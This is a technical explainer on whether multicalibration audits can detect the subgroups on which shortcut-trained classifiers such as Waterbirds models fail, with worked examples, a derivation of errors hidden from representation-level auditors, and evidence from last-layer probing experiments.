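# Can a multicalibration audit find the groups on which a shortcut-trained classifier fails?

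## What a multicalibration audit promises and what a shortcut failure is

A model that outputs probabilities is multicalibrated when those probabilities match the frequency of outcomes in the whole population and within every group that a chosen collection of functions can pick out. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this standard as a safeguard against discrimination. In one of its examples, a lender's model gives every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan, so the lender turns away the members who would have repaid. A multicalibration audit searches for groups that a finished model treats this way.

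The same search might also help with a very different fault. Image classifiers often rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data, such as the background behind an animal, and they fail when the animal appears against a different background. The images they get wrong also form a group, which is usually small and unlabelled.

### Predicted probabilities and calibration

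Suppose a weather model outputs 0.6 for rain tomorrow. Tomorrow will be wet or dry, and neither result shows that 0.6 was the right number. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the subject, start from this difficulty: nobody ever sees the true probability, only the outcome. Calibration gives the number a meaning over many cases. Collect all the days on which the model outputs 0.6, and it should rain on 60% of them. Write Y for the outcome (1 or 0), X for the input and p(X) for the prediction. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

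E[Y | p(X) = v] = v,

where E stands for the average and the bar for "among the cases in which".

Calibration is useful to anyone who has to act on a forecast. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9, so it is best to carry one whenever the true probability of rain is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, a person with no other information does best by applying the same rule to the forecast probability.

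Calibration is also a weak property. A model that predicts the yearly average rate of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Two calibrated models can give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days. An average can also hide an error in a subgroup. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated over all patients but wrong for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to move the overall figure much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a group in which half the members are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. A model that gives everyone in the group a probability of one half is calibrated on the group but uninformative about each member.

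### Auditors and violations

To find such errors, an audit uses *auditors*. An auditor is a function g that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. The simplest kind marks a group, with weight 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The *auditor class* is the set of all auditors that an audit may use, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. For each auditor, the *violation* is the average of the weight times outcome minus prediction:

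violation of g = E[ g(X) · (Y − p(X)) ].

If g marks a group, a positive violation means that the model's predictions for that group are too low on average, a negative one means they are too high, and zero means this auditor finds no error. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) defines the violation with this sign. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) subtracts the outcome from the prediction instead, which flips the sign but changes nothing else as long as the class contains the negative of each auditor.

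A model is *multiaccurate* if the violation is close to zero for every auditor in the class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show why this is not enough. Suppose everyone in a group has a one-half chance of the outcome, and a model outputs 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The average prediction over the group is exactly right, but every individual prediction is off by one half. *Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring the check to hold separately at each value of the predicted probability. For example, among the cases in the group with prediction 0.9, about 90% should have the outcome. Equivalently, multicalibration lets each auditor look at the prediction as well as the input.

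Calibrated multiaccuracy, which Lu and colleagues study, lies between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. It requires multiaccuracy for every auditor and calibration over the whole population, but not calibration inside each group. They point to a growing list of uses for which it can replace multicalibration, and they prove that a model needs fewer training samples to reach it. The difference between the two conditions matters for shortcut failures.

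No real model satisfies any of this exactly, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add two parameters. The tolerance α is the largest gap allowed between a predicted value and the average true probability among the group members who receive it. Their definition also exempts up to a fraction α of each group from this check, since some predicted values will occur only a few times. The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population. Some minimum size is necessary because the observed frequency in a very small group depends mostly on chance.

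Kim and colleagues explain that the auditor class cannot include every possible group, because a model accurate on every group would have to reproduce the label of every case exactly, and a small sample does not contain enough information for that. The class therefore has to be limited, for instance to combinations of four attributes, and the guarantee covers only the groups in it. The 2017 paper gives an algorithm that corrects the model's predictions on one group after another until no group in the class violates the condition. It makes no such correction for a group that no auditor in the class can compute. *Clustered Calibration* (2025), a paper on a complementary method, likewise warns that multicalibration may overlook groups that nobody selected in advance.

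### The benchmark, and groups that exist only in hindsight

"True probability" also needs a definition. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure a model against a *benchmark predictor*, written p*, which gives each case the probability of the outcome conditional on all the information available to the algorithm. This conditioning matters, and they illustrate it with the weather.

Suppose an algorithm has to predict rain a year ahead for ten winter days in each of two cities. It gives every day in city A a probability of 0.8 and every day in city B a probability of 0.2. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two of the days in B, which is as good as a forecast of this kind can be. The mayor of A still complains, because the algorithm was far more pessimistic about her two sunny days than about the eight equally sunny days in B. In the terms above, she has found a group, the sunny days in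 A, on which the prediction was 0.8 and the outcome was always 0.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reject the complaint. A year ahead, nothing distinguished the sunny days in A from the rainy ones, so p* was 0.8 for all ten days. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can assemble a group with terrible predictions by collecting the cases that went wrong, so an auditor has to identify its group from the input alone.

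The reasoning is sound, but what counts as hindsight depends on the information available to the algorithm. With a short-range forecast, the sunny days would have been an ordinary group and the mayor would have had a point. A model can therefore match a benchmark perfectly because the benchmark is based on very little information. The paper concedes something similar about its lending example, where the recorded attributes may be too limited to identify the people who would repay, and multicalibration may then give no meaningful guarantee.

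### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under conditions that differ from the training data. In one example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes were placed elsewhere. It had learned position rather than shape, and nothing in the training data indicated which was intended. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the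 scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

Here "shortcut" means the feature, such as position or the token, and the *causal feature* is the one that determines the label and that the classifier should use to predict it. The standard laboratory example is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The bird determines the label, and the background is the shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

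A standard image network trained on this set reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images, weighted to match the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. That network clearly used the bird to some extent. When the researchers stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%, about what one would expect from a classifier that uses little except the background.

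Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found the same pattern in medical images. They trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on X-rays in which 75% of the patients with the condition also had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. They measured how often a model scores a sick patient above a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. A standard network scored 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together and 0.23 where they did not, so it mostly ranked patients in the second set the wrong way round. Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training calibrates the model to the disease rate in each shortcut group, so it starts from a high probability for patients with a drain and a low one for patients without. Both are correct for the training data, but on a test set where the two groups have equal disease rates, the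 model overestimates the probability of disease for patients with a drain and underestimates it for patients without.

Larger models have not solved the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 (where 1 is perfect) with accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on a test with two simultaneous shortcuts, which is indistinguishable from zero. The size and quality of the training data helped more.

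### The two-feature example

A toy version of Waterbirds shows most of what an audit can and cannot find. It has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and two features, each 0 or 1. The causal feature C is 1 for a waterbird, and the label equals C. The shortcut S is 1 for a water background and equals C in 95% of cases. The model uses only S. It outputs 0.95 when S is 1 and 0.05 when S is 0, which are the actual shares of waterbirds over water and over land, as Kina and Petersen's account would predict.

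| Case | Share of cases | Outcome | Prediction | Outcome minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (C=1, S=1) | 47.5% | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Landbird on land (C=0, S=0) | 47.5% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Waterbird on land (C=1, S=0) | 2.5% | 1 | 0.05 | +0.95 |
| Landbird on water (C=0, S=1) | 2.5% | 0 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The model is perfectly calibrated. It outputs 0.95 on half of all cases, and 47.5 out of every 50 of those, or 95%, are waterbirds. The same calculation holds at 0.05. But the last two rows are the *failure group*, in which the shortcut and the causal feature disagree. They make up 5% of cases, and the model gets every one of them wrong with 95% confidence.

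Suppose that an auditor could mark the failure group exactly. It would find no violation of multiaccuracy, because the model's predictions are 0.95 too low on waterbirds on land and 0.95 too high on landbirds on water, and the two rows are the same size, so the errors cancel. Since the model is also calibrated overall, it would satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy with this auditor alone. It would fail multicalibration, because every member of the failure group with prediction 0.95 has outcome 0. An auditor that marked only one of the two rows would catch the error under either multiaccuracy or multicalibration.

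The tolerance needs the same care. An auditor that marks all waterbirds finds that the model's average prediction for them is 0.905 when it should be 1, a gap of 0.095 within the group. Kim and colleagues and Lu and colleagues average over the entire population, which halves the violation to 0.0475, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.05. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average within the group, but their calibration condition exempts a fraction α of each group. At α = 0.05, the exemption covers exactly the 5% of waterbirds that stand on land. The remaining predictions are off by exactly 0.05, and the model passes again. An auditor that marks only the waterbirds on land finds a gap of 0.95, larger than any sensible tolerance, but the guarantee covers this group only if γ is 2.5% or less.

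This assumes that someone can identify these groups. If S were the only information available, the benchmark p* would be 0.95 over water and 0.05 over land. The model would match its benchmark, and the failure group, like the sunny days in city A, could be identified only once the labels were known. If the bird is also visible, p* is 1 or 0, and the model is badly wrong on one case in twenty. A photograph shows the bird, but the auditors may take something other than the photograph as input, and they may be too simple to recognise a bird in whatever input they take. The question is therefore whether any auditor in the class can compute the failure group.

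## Four reasons an audit can miss the failing group

Suppose an audit of the shortcut model in the two-feature example reports no violation, although the model is wrong with 95% confidence on every landbird over water. The audit could have missed this group for four reasons. The input may not record the bird. The input may record the bird, but the network may have discarded that information before reaching its *representation*, the vector from which the last layer computes the prediction. The representation may retain the information, but the class may contain no auditor that can compute the group from it. Or the class may contain such an auditor, but the audit data may include too few failing cases, or none.

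These faults need very different remedies, so the audit's designer should work out which ones are possible before running the audit. For example, a richer set of auditors won't help if the input contains no information about the bird.

| Where the group gets lost | The two-feature example in that situation | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The file lists only the background of each photograph | Recording something about the bird |
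| Representation | The photograph shows the bird, but the network's vector holds only S | Auditors that read the photograph or another model's representation, and retraining below the last layer |
| Auditor class | The vector holds S and C, but no auditor combines them | A richer auditor class |
| Audit data | Every audit photograph has the usual background | Collecting mismatched photographs |

### Two ways for the causal feature to be missing

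"The causal feature is missing" can describe the input or the representation, and the difference decides what to do next.

If the input lists only the background, no function of it, however complex, separates landbirds over water from waterbirds over water, and the shortcut model already matches its benchmark. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention an extreme case in their lending example, where the only recorded attribute is membership in the poor community. The auditor then needs a new measurement. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that screens X-rays from many hospitals. A hospital using it may have much less computing power than the developer, but it has doctors' observations and patients' medical histories. The model may be multicalibrated for complex functions of the X-ray and still not be for a very simple function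 of this new information.

Leaving a feature out of the input does little harm if the remaining features can stand in for it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, trained a logistic regression to predict from demographic records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they left out the group attribute, the model was only slightly less well calibrated for each group, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. A shortcut is a poor stand-in because it works in 95% of cases and the failure group consists of the other 5%.

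The photograph may instead show the bird while the network's representation has lost it. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a network computes its representation from the input, so an auditor with the input and enough computing power could compute it too. An outside representation, such as an expert's notes, may contain information that no computation on the input can supply. Their "representation-aware" auditors receive the representation in addition to the input and the prediction, so it can only help them. A same-representation audit replaces the input with the representation, so the auditors lose whatever the network discarded. The remedy is to let them read the photograph or a different network's representation. Repairing the model requires retraining the layers that discarded the bird.

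Poor accuracy on the failure group does not show that the representation has lost information about the bird. The early-stopped Waterbirds network may have had a representation that contained this information and a last layer that did not use it. Experiments with coloured digits in *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) suggest that the representation matters. Across networks trained with increasingly strong links between colour and digit class, worst-group accuracy correlated with how much the representation depended on class rather than colour. But an audit needs to test a particular model, and this correlation is across models.

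A gap in the input is easier to check for, by testing whether a person given exactly the same input can do what the model cannot. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, analysed such a comparison for atelectasis (partial or complete lung collapse) on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, three radiologists did no better than eight leading algorithms. But all eight algorithms diagnosed the condition in the same 148 patients, and the published rates imply that 42 of them did not have it. The radiologists correctly ruled it out in 18, 20 and 8 of those 42, though they also missed it in between 7 and 29 of the 106 patients who had it. They saw only the X-ray, so the image contained a signal that the algorithms did not use.

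This is decent evidence that the input contained the signal. But the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the agreement may come from habits that radiologists share. The comparison also doesn't show whether the networks lost the signal in their representations or only in their last layers.

In the same paper's second experiment, the cause is less clear. People looked at photographs of groups who had just tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. Alur and colleagues built a predictor that no decision tree of depth five or less could substantially improve. It was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best cohort of people. Yet the human guesses still helped to predict the outcome among cases with similar scores.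 Perhaps the 33 features leave out something visible in the photograph, or perhaps they contain it but shallow trees are too weak to extract it. Alur and colleagues allow for both explanations at once. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives the limiting case: if the model class contains every efficiently computable function, an expert whose prediction no member can reproduce must have information that the data lack. In practice, an auditor who suspects a gap in the input can enlarge the class step by step and check whether the human predictions stop helping.

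### Weak auditors and thin data

When the representation does hold the bird, the auditor class may still be too weak. A class of linear functions leaves out many groups that a representation holds. Even if the class contains the group, the audit may not find it among the many candidates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated model is in general as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, the problem of finding a function that correlates at least a little with the labels whenever some function in the class correlates with them. Computer scientists consider this problem very hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) adds that estimating the multicalibration error of a finished model can be computationally harder than learning a new multicalibrated model. An audit that searches a large class with a heuristic may therefore miss a violation.

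An audit can also miss a failing group because its sample contains too few examples of that group. An audit sample of 500 images with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set would contain about six waterbirds on land on average, and a sample of 100 would have a 31% chance of containing none. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a bound on the number of examples needed to learn a multicalibrated model. It grows with 1/γ to the power 1.5 and 1/α to the power 5.5, where γ is the smallest group size covered and α is the tolerance. Halving the smallest group size therefore multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), which measures the error slightly differently, reports that the sample needed grows with the seventh power of one over the target error for the original method and the fourth power for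 later randomised methods. These figures are for learning a model, and testing one group chosen in advance takes far fewer examples, but they illustrate why covering small groups with a small tolerance takes so many.

If the audit data contain no failing cases, a better auditor cannot help. If every audit picture has the training layout and the network that told stars from moons by position classifies them all correctly, outcome minus prediction is close to zero for every picture. The violation is then close to zero for every auditor, including one that recognises shapes perfectly. This is easy to overlook because audit data are usually set aside from the original collection and so have the same layout.

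### The error that auditors on the representation cannot detect

We can derive exactly how much of a group's error a same-representation audit can find, using only the rule that an overall average equals the weighted average of the averages within subsets.

Write R for the representation and p(R) for the prediction, since the last layer reads nothing else. Let G be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. G may depend on anything, including features that R does not hold. The error on the group, in the same units as a violation, is

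E[ G · (Y − p(R)) ].

Now look only at cases with the same representation. Let g(R) = E[G | R] be the share of group members among them. Because p(R) is the same for all these cases, the average error is

E[ G · (Y − p(R)) | R ] = E[ G · Y | R ] − g(R) · p(R).

The *covariance* of G and Y given R is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or E[G·Y | R] − g(R) · E[Y | R]. It is zero when, among cases with the same representation, knowing who belongs to the group says nothing about the outcome. Substituting it gives

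E[ G · (Y − p(R)) | R ] = g(R) · (E[Y | R] − p(R)) + Cov(G, Y | R).

Averaging over all representations then gives the split:

**E[ G · (Y − p(R)) ] = E[ g(R) · (Y − p(R)) ] + E[ Cov(G, Y | R) ].**

The first term on the right is the *visible part*. It is the violation of the auditor g, which reads only R, so an audit finds this part if its class contains g or an auditor close to it. The covariance term is the *hidden part*, which no auditor on the representation can detect. The violation of any such auditor a(R) is E[ a(R) · (E[Y | R] − p(R)) ], which does not involve G. Exchanging group members and non-members that share the same representation would therefore change the hidden part but leave every violation the same.

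Landbirds over water (S = 1, C = 0) are half of the failure group. If the representation holds only S, the model predicts 0.95 for every photograph with S = 1, because 95% of them show waterbirds. The other 5% are the group members. The visible part is 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.95) = 0. No landbird has outcome 1, so the average of G·Y is 0 and the covariance is 0 − 0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475. Photographs with S = 0 contain no members and contribute nothing. Half of all photographs have S = 1, so the hidden part is −0.02375. The group makes up 2.5% of cases, so this is −0.95 per member. The whole error is hidden, and it is as large as it could be for a group of this size in these data, because a photograph over water is in the group exactly when its outcome is 0.

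The other term, the visible part, is nonzero when the model is badly calibrated. If the last layer output 0.99 over water instead of 0.95, the visible part would be 0.5 × 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.99) = −0.001 and the hidden part would still be −0.02375. An auditor that marks all photographs over water would find a violation of −0.02, and the developer could correct the prediction to 0.95. The audit would have worked as designed, but the error on each landbird over water would only fall from 0.99 to 0.95.

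The hidden term also appears in research on lending. American credit card and car loan companies are not allowed to ask applicants about race, so regulators have estimated it from surname and address. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) studied an estimate of each group's approval rate that weights every applicant by their probability of belonging to the group. They proved that, in large samples, its error is minus the average covariance of membership and approval given the address or other proxy, divided by the size of the group. This is the same quantity as the −0.95 above, with the sign reversed because they subtract the truth from the estimate. In one of their invented examples, the true gap in approval rates between two groups is 10 percentage points, but their numbers give a weighted estimate of 18.4.

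The error disappears if approval and group are independent given the proxy. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the estimate is biased exactly when decisions depend on race after accounting for other features, which is what an investigator is looking for. Same-representation audits have the same problem, because the hidden part is large when the group's outcomes differ from those of other cases that the representation cannot distinguish from it.

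Liu and colleagues compare a model with a benchmark that uses both the features and the group attribute. They divide the model's excess squared loss into the parts due to imperfect training, the limits of the function class, and what the group attribute adds to the features. If S is the only feature and C plays the role of the attribute, the first two parts are zero and the third is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is the model's entire squared loss. Further training on the same features could not reduce it.

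### An optimal last layer passes every same-representation audit

Call a last layer optimal for its representation if it outputs the true average outcome for each value of R, so that p(R) = E[Y | R]. Then for every auditor a(R),

E[ a(R) · (Y − p(R)) ] = E[ a(R) · (E[Y | R] − p(R)) ] = 0.

No group appears in this line, so it holds whichever group fails and however badly. It covers multicalibration as well as multiaccuracy, because the prediction is a function of R and is therefore available to any auditor that reads R. The argument is standard. Liu and colleagues use it to show that the average outcome given any transformation of the features *and* the group attribute is calibrated for that group. The shortcut model's last layer is optimal in this sense but has no access to C, so its calibration does not extend to the groups that C defines.

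An audit that reads only a classifier's representation detects only errors that a better last layer could correct. Gollakota and colleagues restate a known result that if some auditor has violation β > 0, then adding β times the auditor's weight to each prediction, and cutting off anything outside 0 to 1, lowers the average squared loss by at least β². When the auditor reads only the representation, the corrected prediction is still a function of the representation, so it is a better last layer. Conversely, if a better last layer exists, the difference E[Y | R] − p(R), where R is the representation and p(R) is the current prediction, is itself an auditor, and its violation equals the squared loss that the better layer would save. Such an audit is useful for checking a last layer, but it can miss a shortcut failure completely.

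Some practical methods come close to this kind of audit. *Clustered Calibration* proposes finding neglected subpopulations by exploring how the model maps the sample space. If the clusters depend only on the representation R, the method can improve calibration without separating a landbird over water from a waterbird over water.

Another common design adds a second output to a network to predict how large the error will be on each input. In the two-feature example, a model's prediction p already implies an expected squared loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for every photograph. The actual loss is 0.0025 when bird and background match and 0.9025 when they do not, which averages 0.0475 for each background. A second output that uses only S therefore cannot improve on the model's own estimate. Gollakota and colleagues prove more generally that if an error-predicting output on a classifier's own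 representation improves much on the model's own estimate, the prediction output is not optimal.

"Optimal" is a stronger condition than "trained to the lowest loss". In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note that in logistic regression, a common form of last layer, the solution with the lowest loss need not even be calibrated, because the true average outcome may not fit the logistic formula. An audit with flexible auditors may therefore report violations on a fully trained last layer, and a more flexible layer would remove them.

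Auditors that take the photograph as input can find faults in the whole network. Błasiok and colleagues consider auditors that are networks with k nodes and models that are networks with n nodes. They prove that, for all but (k+2)/α values of n, any model whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible at its size has no violation above √(α + ε). A large violation at the input level is therefore usually a sign that a network of the same size could do better. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. The violation on landbirds over water is only 0.02375, so ruling it out requires α below about 0.00056. With auditors of 100 nodes, the theorem then allows roughly 180,000 exceptional network sizes. The theorem also does not cover particular training methods, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against taking it to mean that ordinary training automatically produces fairness.

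### Is the failure group only hindsight?

A defender of the shortcut model could reply that the failure group is just a list of the model's errors, like the sunny days in city A. The label in the two-feature example equals C, so the photographs in which S differs from C are also the ones in which S differs from the label, and the model gets those wrong.

The reply would be correct if defining the group really required the label. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with letting auditors use the label. Suppose the class of auditors contains the constant 1 and the label Y. To pass the first auditor, a predictor's output must equal the average label at every predicted value. To pass both, the label must also have zero variance at each predicted value. If the labels are at all random given the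 input, no predictor can pass both, not even one that outputs the exact probability for every input. That predictor always passes when groups depend on the input alone.

Wu and colleagues use groups that depend on the label for a different purpose, to find predictors that stay reliable when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. In one of their examples, the most accurate predictor combines a cause of the outcome with an effect of it and fails an audit on these groups, while a predictor that uses only the cause passes. Failing this kind of audit is not evidence that a model's probabilities are wrong for the data at hand.

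Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds a group that did better than predicted. Either the learning algorithm overlooked the group's potential or the members were lucky. They hold the algorithm responsible for the groups it could have identified efficiently from the data. For the birds, the question is therefore whether C can be identified before the label is known. If the file lists only the background, C can't be identified, and the model should pass. If the auditors have the photograph, they can look for a landbird over water without the label, and the model should be held responsible for its errors there. Medical cases can fall on either side. A collapsed lung that shows on the X-ray belongs to a legitimate group, but one that only a later scan could reveal does not, unless the scan is part of the input.

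An auditor can find the failing group even if it recognises birds much less accurately than the model, so relying on such an auditor doesn't make the model unnecessary. Suppose a crude bird detector is right 80% of the time whatever the background, while the shortcut model is right 95% of the time. The auditor marks photographs with a water background in which the detector reports a landbird. The marked group contains 80% of the landbirds over water, or 2% of all cases, and 20% of the waterbirds over water, another 9.5%. Waterbirds make up 83% of this group, but the model predicts 95%. The gap of 12 points exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 within the group, and the detector never used a label from the audit data.

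An auditor also has to choose which information to use when defining groups. Gopalan and Hu write that the data and computing resources available to the predictor dictate which subgroups to consider. For a neural network, the available data could mean the photograph or the network's representation of it. An auditor who uses the representation will not count the shortcut as a failure, because the network has already discarded the information that would reveal it. The photograph is the fairer standard, because the developer had the photographs and could have trained a network that used the bird.

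Even when groups are defined on the input, an auditor can still choose them with hindsight. If the auditor class is rich enough to single out individual photographs, it can group together the model's errors in the audit sample without using labels to assign membership. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) makes this criticism of an earlier attempt to audit all possible subgroups, which creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. Its method limits the auditor to a class of functions with bounded *VC dimension*, a measure of the class's capacity to fit arbitrary patterns, so that a group found in the sample is likely to fail on new data as well. For the crude bird detector, the equivalent precaution is to fix the detector first and then measure the gap on photographs that were not used to build it.

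## Testing whether the representation still contains the causal feature

To test whether the network's representation still holds information about the bird, an audit's designer can freeze the network and fit a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on its representation. The designer then measures how well the probe recognises the bird when the background doesn't indicate which bird it is. This test takes fairly little compute.

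### How to run the test

1. Collect labelled cases that the network did not see in training and in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. For the birds, this means equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, so that a classifier using only the background is right half the time.
2. Pass each case through the frozen network and store its representation.
3. On some of the cases, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the representation.
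4. On the remaining cases, measure the accuracy for each combination separately and keep the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy.
5. Do the same for a network trained without the shortcut, for example on photographs with random backgrounds, and compare the two figures.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this kind of probe both to test the representation and to repair the classifier, since the fitted probe can replace the network's last layer. They kept every case from the smallest combination and drew the same number at random from each of the others, then averaged the weights of probes fitted to ten such draws. They also added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because they had few cases relative to the number of features.

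The result depends on whether the cases are new to the network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with a last layer fitted on held-out photographs and 90.2% with one fitted on training photographs. The gap was larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, with accuracies of 88.3% and 80.7%.

The probe should also be simple, because a flexible one might learn to recognise birds from the probe photographs themselves, and its score would no longer measure what the network had learned. In one experiment on Waterbirds, a new last layer fitted on the balanced photographs reached 93.1%, while retraining every layer from scratch on the same photographs reached 35.6%. The balanced set was evidently too small to train a network to recognise birds, so the new last layer must have relied on what the frozen layers had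 already learned.

### Evidence that networks keep the causal feature

Kirichenko and colleagues first tried a simpler check, removing the shortcut from the test images. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary photographs and on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary photographs and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained without any photographs of birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94.0%. Training on grey backgrounds alone gave 95.5% on grey photographs, so the shortcut had only slightly reduced the networks' ability to recognise birds.

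Removing the shortcut can be misleading because a network may treat the blank area as evidence for one of the classes. This could happen in *Dominoes*, a set of two-part images whose top half contains the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half contains the causal feature, which is a digit from a harder pair, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. A blank top half looks more like a 1 than a 0 because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A probe avoids this problem because it leaves the images intact.

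When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Yet in the version with two digits, a probe on the same representation reached about 99%. In all three versions, at correlations of 95% and 99%, the probes nearly matched a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone.

An experiment with coloured digits shows the same thing across a range of correlations. There are five classes and five colours, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

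| Share of training digits in the colour linked to their class | Worst-group accuracy of the original network | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the link between colour and class scored 94.5%. So the representation lost little that a linear classifier could use when the correlation was 95% or lower. It lost much more at higher correlations, but the probe still did far better than guessing when the correlation was 100%.

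Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The gains were smaller on two text benchmarks. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate and the shortcut is negation words, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is a mention of groups such as women or Muslims, it rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. These results are about as good as those of group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training case.

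*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) refitted the last layer after ordinary training and after group DRO to test whether group DRO also teaches the network better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method of group-robust training improved on ordinary training by more than 1 to 2% once both had a new last layer. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers already weighted the features almost as well as possible.

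This is encouraging for an audit because it implies that much of a shortcut failure may be an error in the last layer, where an audit that uses the same representation can find it.

### How much of the score comes from elsewhere

A probe can score highly even if the network did not learn the causal feature from its training data. Two controls help to rule out other explanations for a high score.

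One control is a network trained on the shortcut alone. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top halves of the Dominoes images, which don't contain the causal feature, and then fitted probes for the bottom halves. The probes reached 92.5% for the second digit, 92.1% for the coat or dress and 61.4% for the car or truck. Networks trained on complete images with correlations of 95% or 99% did better in all three versions. At a correlation of 100%, they did better only in the two-digit version, with 99%. The 0% failures in the clothing and vehicle versions are therefore weak evidence that networks learn a causal feature they don't need.

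The other control is the network before it is trained on Waterbirds. Most Waterbirds studies start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a probe on such a network before any training on Waterbirds and obtained 88.2%, compared with 92.9% afterward. With a larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird types, the result rose from 94.0% to 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

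Starting from random weights makes the difference plain. Kirichenko and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies after refitting the last layer:

| How the layers below were trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| On ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| On the benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| On ImageNet, then on the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The Waterbirds training set is too small for a network to learn to recognise birds from scratch, and the probe did barely better than chance. CelebA is a better example of a network learning features despite a shortcut, because training on it raised the pretrained network's score by 15 points.

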